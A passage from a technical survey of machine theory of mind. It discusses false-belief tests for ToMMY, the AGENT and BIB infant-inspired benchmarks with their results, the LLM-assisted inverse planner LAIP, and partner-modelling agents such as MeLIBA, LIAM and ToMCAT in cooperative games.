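| 5 | It enters the key room, and the light comes on | Both, to compare with where the keys are now |

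At stage 5, the observer has to predict the successor representation. Suppose the box was red, and the red key was on the left and the blue key on the right, but the keys have since been swapped. The actor will go left, find the blue key there and start searching for the red one. An observer that has forgotten where the keys were will predict that the actor goes straight to the red key on the right. An observer that has forgotten the colour of the box cannot tell which key the actor is looking for.

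Past episodes in this task show how far the actor can see, which matters because an actor with a wide view may notice the change as soon as it enters. The observer cannot learn the actor's goal from these episodes, because the box sets the goal afresh each time.

Nguyen and colleagues scored the observers by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual successor representations, with discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. This score depends on what the actor does, unlike the divergence in ToMnet's swap test. ToMMY's divergence was lower than ToMnet's, but the paper shows this result, like its other comparisons of the two, only in a chart without the numbers.

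Divergence can fall because the observer remembers the colour of the box or because it recognises a false belief, and the chart does not separate the two effects. Remembering the colour improves the prediction even if the keys have stayed where they were, and even for an observer that disregards the actor's beliefs.

The result also doesn't show that the store of keys and values was responsible. The store holds only past episodes. The old key positions and the colour of the box belong to the current episode, and they reach the prediction through the ten queries and the latest summary of that episode. In the examples Nguyen and colleagues plotted, the queries included moments in the key room and the box room. When moments from the ball room got high weights at first, the second weighting reduced them. An observer with the queries but without the store might have done as well on this task.

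### What the observer still sees

Unlike ToMnet, which sees the keys as they move, ToMMY has to detect afterwards that they are no longer where they were, which requires memory. But it does not have to reason about anything hidden when it makes its prediction. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the observer has no false belief at stage 5, because the light is on and it can see where the keys are.

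ToMMY also sees everything the actor sees during an episode, because it sees the whole lit room and the actor sees part of the same room. The earlier formula for an ideal observer with a full view therefore still works, since ToMMY's own record contains everything the formula requires. ToMMY does not have to consider what the dark rooms might contain, as it would if the actor had seen something there that ToMMY had missed.

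Between stages 4 and 5, the observer's information about the keys can be as outdated as the actor's. The researchers did not ask for a prediction then, and doing so would have been a poor test. If the observer assumed that the keys were still where it last saw them, it would correctly predict the actor's path to the old position without attributing any belief to the actor. The task becomes a false-belief test only when the light comes on and the observer knows more than the actor.

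The training labels also reveal more than the actor's movements do. Unlike ToMnet in its last experiment, ToMMY receives no belief labels, but its intention labels carry some of the same information. An actor labeled "go to the red key" thinks it knows where the key is, while one labeled "find the red key" does not. When an actor discovers that its key is gone, its label can change from "go to" to "find" even before it turns away. Such labels would be about as hard to obtain for people as belief labels.

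Finally, the actors all follow the same script, though they differ in the colour they want and how far they see. The test with five rooms changes the world but not their behaviour. The hidden obstacles in Trait-ToM give the actor a bigger advantage over the observer than anything in the light rooms does, although they were only a small part of that study.

### Observers with less to go on

Cuzzolin's formal definition of machine theory of mind starts from the environment as the observer perceives it, so a full view is a special case. In recent work, the learned observer with the least direct information is the one from Doering and colleagues with separate outputs for beliefs and desires. It receives only the coordinates of an agent's walks. From ten past walks, five recent ones and the beginning of the current one, it must predict which of 24 places the agent is heading for.

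The simulator makes some agents believe that up to five of these places are closed, although all are open. The observer has to infer this from the agent no longer going to a place it used to visit, because what the agent has seen does not reveal it. To learn to do this, the observer trains on the agents' actual beliefs, desires and destinations.

After half of the current walk, ToMMY named the right destination for 36% of walks, for both familiar and new agents. After the whole walk, it was right for 56% of walks by familiar agents and 57% of walks by new ones. An inverse planner that knew how agents choose their routes was right for 35% of the familiar agents' walks at the halfway point and 93% at the end.

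The beliefs were much harder to recover. Doering and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of the observer's "closed" marks that matched the agent's beliefs with the share of the agent's "closed" beliefs that the observer found. The observer scored 0.39 when agents believed 13.5% of places were closed, and 0.52 in a version where they believed about 30% were. The researchers conclude that the rarity of such beliefs had limited the observer's score. But marking every place as closed would score about 0.24 in the original version and 0.46 in the other, so the observer's lead over that strategy shrank.

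Removing the belief output changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point. When the researchers edited it to indicate that the agent believed its actual destination was closed, the predicted probability of that destination, measured halfway through the walk, fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. The observer can therefore predict where agents go without relying much on what it infers about their beliefs.

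Other recent systems restrict the view further but infer only goals. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the observer moves around a grid and sees a 5-by-5 area in front of it. If the actor is outside this area, the observer receives only the signal "not observed". *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) trains a separate policy on demonstrations for each possible goal, then selects the one that best explains the part of a path seen so far. This improved the F1 score by up to 0.4 on noisy paths. Neither observer has to recognise that an actor is mistaken about the world.

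*Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (Zhou and Kong, 2026) limits the observer to first-person video and sound. The observer has to predict where another person thinks the observer is. The method uses existing models without further training. One model extracts the other person's position and orientation from the video, and a second judges whether that person can see the observer or has to rely on hearing. On questions with three or four possible answers, a single model answering directly was correct 34% of the time, and this method was correct at most 51% of the time. Much of the difficulty was in perception, since the first model judged the other person's orientation correctly only 60% of the time from video alone. The correct answers come from a dataset made for locating people and objects, so they presumably reflect where the observer really was rather than what anyone believed.

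An observer with a limited view can also be wrong about the world when it makes its prediction, though ToMMY never is. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with a robot that follows a person through a house where someone has moved most of the objects. The robot keeps one map of where it thinks things are and another of where it thinks the person believes they are. Whenever it sees the person, it estimates the route they have taken and which objects on its own map they could have seen, then updates the second map.

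Kolb and colleagues programmed these rules by hand, so the robot does not learn them from people's behaviour. In a simulated house where nothing had moved, its maps were off by less than 25 centimetres per object, partly because of inaccuracies in the simulator. Larger errors in the robot's own map can carry over into its map of what the person believes. If the robot wrongly thinks that a cup is still in the kitchen and sees the person look around the kitchen, it will conclude that the person also believes the cup is there. The person may have seen that the cup is gone, but the rules don't let the robot infer this from what the person does next.

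## Tests modelled on infant studies, where scenes differ from training

ToMnet and ToMMY were tested on actors much like the ones they had trained on, so an observer could pass by learning patterns that no longer hold when the scene changes. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) and *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) test for this by taking scenes from experiments with infants and making the test scenes differ from the training scenes.

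### Surprise as a measurement

In the violation-of-expectation method, an infant watches several similar events and then another that either fits the pattern or breaks it. Psychologists measure how long the infant looks, and infants tend to look longer when the event breaks the pattern. Gandhi and colleagues based one of their tasks on a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, in which infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear, although this was the more familiar movement. They seem to have expected the hand to reach for the same toy, not to the same place.

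For a neural network, prediction error replaces looking time. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), which uses the method for physics, states the assumption that a model whose predictions capture how the world works should have lower error on plausible videos than on implausible ones. The usual score is the percentage of video pairs in which the surprising video gets the higher error, so guessing gives 50%. A model can score highly even if it predicts both videos badly, as long as it does worse on the surprising one, for whatever reason.

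### Four scenarios and a worked trial

AGENT consists of 3D animations in which a sphere, cone or cube moves among walls, ramps, platforms and gaps. There are four scenarios:

- **Goal preferences.** The agent chooses one of two objects. In the surprising video, it later goes to the other one.
- **Action efficiency.** The agent takes a detour or jumps to get past an obstacle. In a typical surprising video, the obstacle has gone but the agent moves as before.
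- **Unobserved constraints.** The agent jumps or takes a curved path behind a screen. The screen then falls, and in the surprising video there is nothing behind it that would justify the effort.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs.** The agent shows how much effort each of two objects is worth to it. In the surprising video, it then chooses the one it values less.

The scenarios comprise 13 types of trial, designed so that simple rules fail. In one efficiency type, for example, the wall is still present but no longer in the way, so a model that has learned to predict a jump whenever a wall is present will fail. The benchmark has 1,920 training trials, none of which contain surprising videos, and 480 pairs of test trials.

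A cost-reward trial starts with four familiarisation videos, each with a single object. Suppose that climbing a low wall costs the agent 1 point, a medium wall 2 and a high wall 3:

| Object | Wall | What the agent does | What the object is worth to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Medium | Climbs over | More than 2 |
| Blue | High | Gives up | Less than 3 |
| Red | Low | Climbs over | More than 1 |
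| Red | Medium | Gives up | Less than 2 |

In the test video, the two objects appear together for the first time, with no walls. The agent should go to the blue object, so the surprising video shows it going to the red one. The agent climbed over a wall for each object and gave up once on each, so the observer has to compare the heights of the walls. It cannot expect the agent to repeat an earlier choice, because it has never seen the agent choose between the two.

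### ToMnet-G and BIPaCK

Shu and colleagues tested a learned observer and one with built-in knowledge. In the main experiments, both were given the true position, size, colour and type (agent, object or obstacle) of everything in the scene, so they did not have to recognise anything in an image.

ToMnet-G extends ToMnet with a graph neural network, which represents each thing in the scene as a node. It computes a character embedding from the familiarisation videos and predicts the agent's path in the test video. Its surprise is the distance between the predicted path and the actual one.

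BIPaCK (short for "Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge") combines a planner with a physics simulator. It assumes that the agent chooses the path with the highest value of

reward for the object reached − total cost of the forces needed

BIPaCK does not know the rewards, the costs or physical properties such as friction, so it tries many settings. For each setting, the planner works out a path, and BIPaCK weights the setting by how close that path is to the one the agent took:

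P(observed path | setting) = exp(−0.2 × distance between the two paths)

A setting whose predicted path is 5 units from the actual path gets a likelihood of 0.37, and one that is 20 units away gets 0.02. BIPaCK calibrates the settings on the training trials, adjusts them to the agent in the familiarisation videos, and measures surprise as the average distance between the predicted and actual paths.

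For comparison, 300 people rated how surprising they found the videos in a quarter of the test trials. Each person saw only one video of a pair. On average, they always rated the surprising video higher, and Shu and colleagues estimated that a single person's ratings would put 91% of pairs in the right order. These are the percentages of pairs ordered correctly:

| | Preferences | Efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward | All |
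|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 95 | 91 | 92 | 87 | 91 |
| **All trial types in training** | | | | | |
| ToMnet-G | 84 | 98 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| BIPaCK | 99 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| **One trial type held out** | | | | | |
| ToMnet-G | 75 | 66 | 69 | 48 | 65 |
| BIPaCK | 98 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| **Whole scenario held out** | | | | | |
| ToMnet-G | 71 | 65 | 73 | 75 | 71 |
| BIPaCK | 98 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 94 |

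ToMnet-G did about as well as people when its training included every type of trial, but much worse when it did not. Oddly, holding out a whole scenario hurt performance less than holding out a single type, probably because it left more training data. To test a new scenario, Shu and colleagues used a network trained on the other three. To test a new type, they trained a separate network on only the remaining types in the same scenario, which for cost-reward trials meant just one type.

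The lowest score in the single-type test was 5%, on efficiency trials in which the surprising path goes straight through a wall. After training on the other efficiency types, ToMnet-G nearly always rated this path less surprising than the agent's normal route. It had apparently learned to predict a nearly straight path, which is the error these trials are meant to detect. When trained on the three other scenarios instead, it scored 85% on the same trials.

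Even ToMnet-G's 90% with full training is partly misleading. It scored 57% on preference trials where both objects were equally easy to reach throughout, so it had barely learned to use an agent's past choices. It scored 100% when the less preferred object was behind a harder obstacle in the test video. Shu and colleagues explain that the agent always avoided the harder obstacle in those trials, so ToMnet-G could predict its path without knowing its preference. Some apparent failures to generalise may therefore be failures to learn the intended skill.

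BIPaCK's performance hardly changed between conditions, but this is a different kind of success because its designers had given it a planner that applies to all four scenarios, including any held out of its training data. Its accuracy dropped most on trials with a smaller wall, where it sometimes misjudged the costs of the agent's actions and expected the agent to walk round a wall that the agent jumped over. BIPaCK also needs an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene and a working model of its physics.

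The unobserved-constraints scenario resembles the reversed Sally-Anne test, since the agent's path reveals something the observer cannot see. But the models did not have to infer the hidden obstacle, because Shu and colleagues removed the screen from the models' input and filled in the missing part of the path by fitting a curve. The models could then compare the path directly with what was behind the screen.

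### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

BIB shows a flat grid world from above, with simple shapes as agents and objects. In each episode, the observer watches eight familiarisation trials and then a test trial with two possible outcomes. There are five sets of tasks:

- **Preference.** The agent keeps choosing the same object in roughly the same place. The objects then change places, and the observer should expect the agent to follow the object.
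- **Multi-agent.** After one agent has shown a preference, the observer should be more surprised if that agent chooses the other object than if a new agent does.
- **Inaccessible goal.** The agent goes to the object it did not prefer. This should be less surprising if walls now surround the preferred one.
- **Efficient action.** The observer should expect an agent that has taken efficient routes to keep doing so when the walls change, but should not expect this of an agent that has made pointless detours.
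- **Instrumental action.** The agent uses a key to remove a green barrier around an object. The observer should expect it to fetch the key again only if the barrier is in the way.

The 28,000 training episodes contain the elements of these tasks but not the combinations. For example, one set shows an agent finding its way to a single object, and another shows it choosing between two objects right beside it. The preference test requires the observer to combine the two. The barrier encloses the agent in training but encloses the object in the test.

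Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet. Two of them, BC-MLP and BC-RNN, predict the agent's next move from video frames and past moves. The third, Video-RNN, predicts the next frame from earlier frames. All three learned the training tasks well. The researchers measured each model's surprise as its largest prediction error during the test trial.

Other researchers then tried three different approaches. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used an inverse planner called HBToM. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, trained a video transformer, which uses attention to relate parts of the current scene to earlier ones. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*,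 built IRENE, which combines a graph neural network with a transformer. These are the percentages of correctly ordered pairs:

| | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Frames, moves | Frames, moves | Frames | Frames | Scene graphs, moves | Exact states |
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
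| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient action | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| Efficient action, inefficient agents only | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental action | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |
| Instrumental action, barrier in the way | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

BC-MLP did worse than chance on preferences because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place. The other two baselines mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. All three were good at predicting efficient routes, but BC-RNN and Video-RNN predicted them almost as strongly for agents that had always made detours. On the instrumental tasks, the baselines mostly predicted that the agent would go straight to the object. This is correct when there is no barrier, and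 they scored about 99% on those trials, but it is wrong when the barrier is in the way.

### Why the Bayesian model did so well

HBToM is hierarchical because it infers each agent's preferences and efficiency β, as well as the agent's goal in each trial. This β has the same role as the β in the corridor example. If the agent cannot reach an object, HBToM rules that object out as a goal.

The preferences have a Dirichlet prior, like the action probabilities of ToMnet's random actors. Suppose there are two objects and α = 1. After an agent has gone to the blue object eight times, the probability that it will do so again is

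(8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9

If the familiar agent now goes to the red object, the observer's probability that red is its goal rises from 0.1 to nearly 1. If a new agent does the same, the probability rises only from 0.5. The familiar agent's choice is therefore more surprising, as the multi-agent task requires. HBToM measures surprise by such changes in its beliefs about the agent's goal, by changes in its estimate of the agent's efficiency, and by how improbable the observed movements are.

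HBToM's near-perfect scores are not directly comparable with those of the neural networks. HBToM receives the exact state of the grid, and its designers specified how agents form preferences and plan routes. They also used synthetic data to tune the classifiers that turn its surprise measures into a plausibility rating. Bortoletto and colleagues left HBToM out of their comparison partly because those data resemble the evaluation set. HBToM's results show that a suitable model of agents is enough to solve these tasks, but not that a system could learn such a model from BIB's training episodes.

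### What the later networks had learned

The video transformer was the first of these neural networks to do well on preferences, but Hein and Diepold found that its predictions were often strange. On instrumental tasks, it gave the key's square as at least a possible first step 47% of the time, although the key was usually far from the agent and had always been next to it in training. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish by the end of the episode even if the agent had not used the key. In 28% of multi-agent episodes, it drew the familiar agent where the new one should have been. The network could therefore order many pairs correctly without an accurate model of how the scene worked.

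Bortoletto and colleagues build IRENE's scene graphs from the data files that accompany the videos, so IRENE does not have to recognise agents and objects in images. It was the first neural network to score well above chance on the multi-agent task, and it did much better than the other networks when the barrier was in the way. But it scored at chance on preferences. This is puzzling, because an observer that cannot tell what an agent prefers should not be able to tell whose preference it is.

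A control experiment by Bortoletto and colleagues suggests an explanation. They trained a version of IRENE whose graphs linked only adjacent things, which often left the agent unconnected to anything else. This version predicted ordinary efficient movement poorly, scoring 32% and 38% on the two tests of it, yet it scored 98% on the multi-agent task and almost 100% on inefficient agents. In both of these, the two outcomes differ in the agent or its history, so a network can pass if that difference happens to raise its prediction error. IRENE's own score on the multi-agent task is therefore weak evidence that it assigns preferences to particular agents.

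Bortoletto and colleagues also varied the training tasks. When they removed the barrier episodes, IRENE's average score on instrumental actions rose from 71.5% to 80.4%. A network that has learned nothing about barriers predicts that the agent will go to the object, which is correct in two of the three instrumental tests. IRENE's overall average barely changed, from 75.4% to 75.1%.

### How infants did on the same benchmark

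BIB's correct answers come from earlier infant studies, most of which used different displays. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the benchmark's own videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom and measured how long they looked. In the main experiment, 47 to 49 infants completed each of six tasks, with efficient and inefficient agents tested separately.

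The infants looked significantly longer at the surprising outcome in only two tasks. They expected agents to follow a preferred object to its new place (p = 0.049) and to take efficient routes (p = 0.008). Their looking times did not differ significantly in the other four tasks, though in the multi-agent task they tended to look longer at the supposedly expected outcome (p = 0.07), perhaps because only that outcome included a new agent. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have treated rearranged walls as a different place and may not have understood what the key did.

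The surprise scores of Gandhi and colleagues' three networks did not resemble the infants'. Stojnić and colleagues compared the standardised scores and found errors of 0.30 to 0.49, whereas a hypothetical model that is never surprised had an error of 0.14. That model's error was low partly because the infants were nearly indifferent on most tasks, but the networks also failed on preferences, where the infants succeeded. The infants did this after eight short videos, whereas the networks had seen thousands of training episodes.

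A model can therefore score high on BIB without thinking like an infant. The video transformer's 34% on inefficient agents counts as a failure because its surprise score was higher when an agent that had always made detours kept making them. But the infants also seem to have expected such agents to behave efficiently in a new setting. HBToM gets nearly all of these pairs right by the benchmark's standard, which the infants did not meet.

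### Where belief is missing

Neither AGENT nor BIB tests false beliefs. Shu and colleagues left them out because they wanted to test abilities that children have before they can pass a false-belief test. Gandhi and colleagues restricted BIB to goals and preferences, and proposed a later benchmark for perceptions and beliefs. In BIB, the observer sees the whole grid and must assume the agent does too. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the infants treated walls as blocking the agent's way but not its view.

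An observer could thus get every answer right while assuming that all agents know everything. The results show that ToMnet-style networks generalise poorly to new kinds of scene, but do not show whether they could attribute a false belief in one. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) later added belief to this kind of test in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*.

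### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

Listing in advance what an agent might want and do, as the designers of BIPaCK and HBToM did, becomes impractical outside a small simulated world. One solution is to have a language model suggest the possibilities and use inverse planning to choose between them. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built such a hybrid, called LAIP:

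1. A language model lists hypotheses about what the actor wants, such as "Japanese food first, then Chinese, then Mexican", and can also assign their prior probabilities.
2. For each hypothesis, the model considers the situation from the actor's point of view and estimates the probability of each possible action.
3. The actor acts.
4. An ordinary program updates the probabilities of the hypotheses with Bayes' rule.

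LAIP was tested in a simulated building with three restaurants. The actor starts in a room from which it can see that the Chinese restaurant is open. It walks through a second room to a third, finds the Japanese restaurant closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. If it had preferred Chinese food, it could have stayed where it was. The best explanation is that it prefers Japanese food and has Chinese food as its second choice.

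LAIP started with 20 equally likely hypotheses and ended with a probability of 48% for the hypothesis that the Japanese restaurant was the actor's favourite. GPT-4o, the language model LAIP used, gave that hypothesis only 1% when prompted for the probabilities directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the actor still turned back, LAIP's probability for this hypothesis was 0.3%, because the actor had rejected its supposed favourite.

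In a second experiment, Gelpí and colleagues compared seven language models on ten routes through the building. LAIP's answers correlated with those of an exact Bayesian model at 0.94 when it used GPT-4o, and at 0.55 or higher when it used any of the others. When asked directly, none of the language models gave answers that correlated significantly with the exact ones. Smaller models benefited most from having a program do the arithmetic.

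The restaurant task involves belief as well as desire, because the actor can be wrong about whether a restaurant is open. But the prompts gave what the actor could see from each room and whether any visible restaurant was open, so LAIP did not have to infer what the actor had seen. That inference was the main difficulty in ToMnet's swap test.

Gelpí and colleagues also tested LAIP on the goal questions in MMToM-QA, a benchmark about a person looking for things in an apartment. They compared it with BIP-ALM, an earlier inverse planner that uses a specially trained language model. These are the percentages of correct answers, divided by the state of the person's belief, with a fourth kind of question included only in the total:

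| | True belief | False belief | Updated belief | All goal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 34.0 |
| BIP-ALM | 77.3 | 68.0 | 30.7 | 61.7 |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | 78.4 | 46.6 | 80.4 | 67.5 |

LAIP had the highest total of the three systems, mainly because it did very well when the person had updated a belief. When the belief was false, it was only four percentage points better than GPT-4 alone and 21 points worse than BIP-ALM. These results are for GPT-4, so they do not show how much a newer language model would gain from the method.

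AutoToM, described in the first section, goes further than LAIP by also adjusting the structure of the actor's model. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) likewise builds models of rational agents as needed.

It is hard to tell whether a test differs from a large language model's training data, because that data may have included the test or something like it. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) turns experiments from developmental psychology into tests for small language models trained mostly on the kind of language that children hear, so researchers know more about what the models learned from. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, instead used a program to generate new stories. Most of the language models they tested tracked a story's events better than its characters' beliefs. The models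 did worse at inferring what a character would do to reach a goal than at answering questions about false beliefs or preferences, and larger models did not always do better.

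## ToMCAT, a teammate that models its partner from its own partial view

In most of the tests so far, the observer only watched. Other researchers have built observers that play with or against the actor. ToMCAT, published in 2025, combines a version of ToMnet with a planner so that an agent in a cooking game can adapt to its partner.

### What changes when the observer acts

A small game from Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, shows how taking part affects what an observer can learn and what its predictions are worth. Two cars drive towards each other, and each driver either swerves or goes straight. These are the observer's points:

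| | Partner swerves | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Observer swerves | 1 | 0 |
| Observer goes straight | 8 | −1 |

They play 13 rounds. The partner follows one of three rules: it swerves if the observer swerved in the last round, in each of the last two, or in each of the last three.

An observer that always goes straight loses a point every round and learns nothing, because all three kinds of partner then go straight too. If it keeps swerving, the partner first swerves in round 2, 3 or 4, which reveals the rule. The observer can then swerve just often enough to make the partner swerve, and go straight when it does. Depending on the rule, this earns an average of 4, 2.7 or 2 points per round. An observer that knows the rule but keeps swerving earns only 1, even though it predicts every move correctly.

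A network that learns from rewards alone may therefore represent its partner only when this helps it choose actions. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, using Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook and serve soup together. They trained recurrent networks with no output for predicting the partner. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve, and the network could tell its partner which job to do.

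A simple decoder could read the partner's speeds from the network's memory more accurately as the episode went on. The decoder did much worse on networks that could not assign the jobs. Kuo and colleagues found that successful decoding is weak evidence that a network uses the information, but this network's behaviour also suggests that it used the speeds. It tended to give partners the job they were faster at, even when their combination of speeds was new to it.

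### MeLIBA, which acts on a belief about its partner

Zintgraf and colleagues wanted an agent that gets as much reward as possible while still learning about its partner. In theory, the agent should maintain a probability for every policy its partner might have, and choose its actions based on both these probabilities and the state of the game. It would then gather information about its partner only if doing so was likely to increase its total reward by the end of the game. The exact calculation is feasible only for very small problems, so their system, MeLIBA, learns an approximation from many games with partners drawn from a prior.

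MeLIBA adopts ToMnet's division into a lasting character, m, and a changing mental state, m_t. One network reads the game so far and gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in m and m_t. These make up MeLIBA's belief about the partner. A second network uses them to predict what the partner will do in the rest of the game. The two networks learn by maximising

E[log P(partner's future actions | m, m_t)] − KL(new belief, previous belief)

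The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the belief has moved in one step. A change in the belief has to improve the predictions enough to make up for this penalty.

A third network, the policy, receives the game state, the means and the standard deviations, and learns from rewards. The standard deviations let it account for uncertainty. An earlier system, LIOM, instead gave its policy a random sample from the belief. If two rules were equally likely, such a policy would act as if the partner were certain to follow the sampled one.

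In the driving game, MeLIBA learned the best strategy. When each part of the belief was a single number, the character value differed between the three rules and the mental state value tracked how many times the observer had swerved. A version without the mental state did not solve the game, because the partner's next move depends on that count. But RL², a recurrent network that learns from rewards alone, also found the best strategy quickly, so this game did not require a separate model of the partner.

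Such a model helped more in a game where two agents collect coloured coins and take them to the matching banks. Two of the three possible partners each collect only one colour, and the third alternates between colours. The observer does best if it works out which colour its partner is collecting and collects the others. MeLIBA, LIOM and the version of MeLIBA without a mental state each earned about 10 points per game, compared with 7.7 for RL² and 1.3 for a policy that could not adapt. The advantage over RL² therefore seems to come from learning to predict the partner, which all three systems did, rather than from the mental state or the measure of uncertainty.

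MeLIBA saw the complete state of the game and every action its partner took, and it met the same three hand-written partners in training and testing. The results show that it can recognise a familiar kind of partner during a game and use that knowledge to its advantage.

### LIAM, which learns from a partner that knows more

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did without the full view. Their system, LIAM, receives only its own observations and actions while it plays. During training, however, it also has to reconstruct what its partner saw and did. An encoder summarises the observer's experience so far in a vector z, and a decoder uses z to predict the partner's observation o and action a. The loss, averaged over the episode, is

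(predicted o − actual o)² − log P(a | z)

After training, the researchers discard the decoder, and the policy acts on z and the observer's current observation.

In one of their games, two agents must each go to the landmark that matches their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send each other messages, and each of the ten possible partners has its own code for the colours. The observer therefore has to learn a fact about the world, its own colour, from an agent that knows it. Rabinowitz and colleagues had left this kind of problem to future work.

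In one episode, the observer was red. At first, LIAM's reconstruction valued all three colours about equally. By step 7 it favoured blue, and the observer set off for the blue landmark while sending messages and seeing how the partner reacted. After the tenth exchange the reconstruction changed to red, and the observer turned towards the red landmark. Across episodes, LIAM identified the observer's colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps. When Papoudakis and colleagues removed the observer's actions, including its messages, from the encoder's input, the observer's rewards fell significantly. The partner's reactions are hard to interpret without knowing what prompted them.

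They also tested LIAM in a foraging game, where it could see four squares in each direction, and in a chase, where it controlled the prey. In all three games, LIAM's rewards were closer to those of a version that was given the partner's observations and actions during play than to those of a recurrent network without a partner model.

The training targets reveal more than a record of the partner's actions would. In the colour game, they include the partner's observation, which contains the fact that the observer lacks, so training supplies the right answer. To train LIAM on people, someone would have to record what those people could see. The partners came from the same ten fixed policies in training and testing. In the foraging game and the chase, they saw everything, so they could not miss a change the way Sally did. Papoudakis and colleagues add that LIAM can learn little about a partner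 whose actions don't affect what the observer sees.

### A game in which everyone has to keep track of everyone

MeLIBA and LIAM learned to play with partners that did not learn. In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022), all the agents learn together and have the same abilities. Three or four of them move around a grid and try to collect every piece of information. On each turn, an agent can move one square and share one piece it knows with agents in neighbouring squares. Every agent sees the whole grid, so it can see that two others have met, but it can't hear what they told each other from further away.

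Agents earn rewards for exchanging pieces of information that are new to the listener. An agent that has all the pieces can go to its base, where it gets a large bonus and forgets what it heard from others. To do well, it seems, an agent should keep track of what the others know and when they have forgotten it.

Sclar and colleagues gave some agents a table showing who knows what. The agent updates it by fixed rules. When it says or hears a piece of information, it marks that piece as known to everyone within earshot, and when an agent uses its base, it clears that agent's entries. The versions differ in how they treat conversations the agent cannot hear. One assumes nobody said anything, another assumes each speaker chose the piece the fewest listeners knew, and a third uses a network to estimate the probabilities. Apart from this network, the agents learn to use the table but not to fill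 it in.

These are the average rewards per agent in three of the twelve settings. The third row is for the version that guesses the most useful piece.

| | 3 agents, 3 pieces, 6 by 6 grid | 4 agents, 4 pieces, 12 by 12 grid | 4 agents, 12 pieces, 6 by 6 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40 | 17 | 13 |
| Recurrent memory | 39 | 32 | 16 |
| Table of who knows what | 37 | 34 | 26 |
| Told what everyone knows | 42 | 55 | 32 |
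| Fixed routine | 39 | 59 | 74 |

Across all settings, the best version with a table earned 42% more on average than agents with an ordinary recurrent memory. It usually earned less than agents that were told what everyone knew. Sclar and colleagues conclude that theory of mind among several agents remains an open problem.

The fixed routine complicates this conclusion. The agents walk to the centre, recite their pieces in turn until they know everything, visit their bases and come back. They keep no record of what the others know, yet when there were more pieces than agents, they earned 92% more on average than learned agents with perfect information about one another. Earning a high reward in this game therefore doesn't require theory of mind, and agents that earn little may simply be planning poorly.

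The hand-built tests have a similar problem. One test was meant to require reasoning about what one agent thinks another agent thinks, but agents with no memory passed it 74% of the time, about as often as those with a table (69% to 75%). On a simpler test of whether an agent remembers what it has heard, even the agents with perfect information made the wrong choice every time on the small grid.

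### Seven kinds of cook

*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) uses a custom kitchen in Overcooked-AI. Two agents fetch onions, put them in pots, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. The team earns 20 points per soup, and an episode lasts 200 steps. A counter in the middle of the kitchen makes it hard for one agent to do all the work.

Each agent also has a profile, a list of weights that determines its own rewards:

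- The Cook gains 5 points for putting an onion in a pot and loses 5 for picking up a dish.
- The Server gains 10 for picking up soup and 5 for delivering it, and loses 5 for picking up an onion.
- The Helper and the Far Helper gain points for both potting onions and picking up soup. The Far Helper also gets a tiny reward for keeping its distance.
- The Sparse agent gets only its share of the team's reward.
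- The Follower loses points for being far from the other agent and may get in its way.
- The Random agent has no rewards at all.

The seven profiles can be combined into 21 pairs of two different profiles. For each pair, the researchers trained two agents together by reinforcement learning and recorded 1,000 episodes, for a total of 21,000 joint trajectories.

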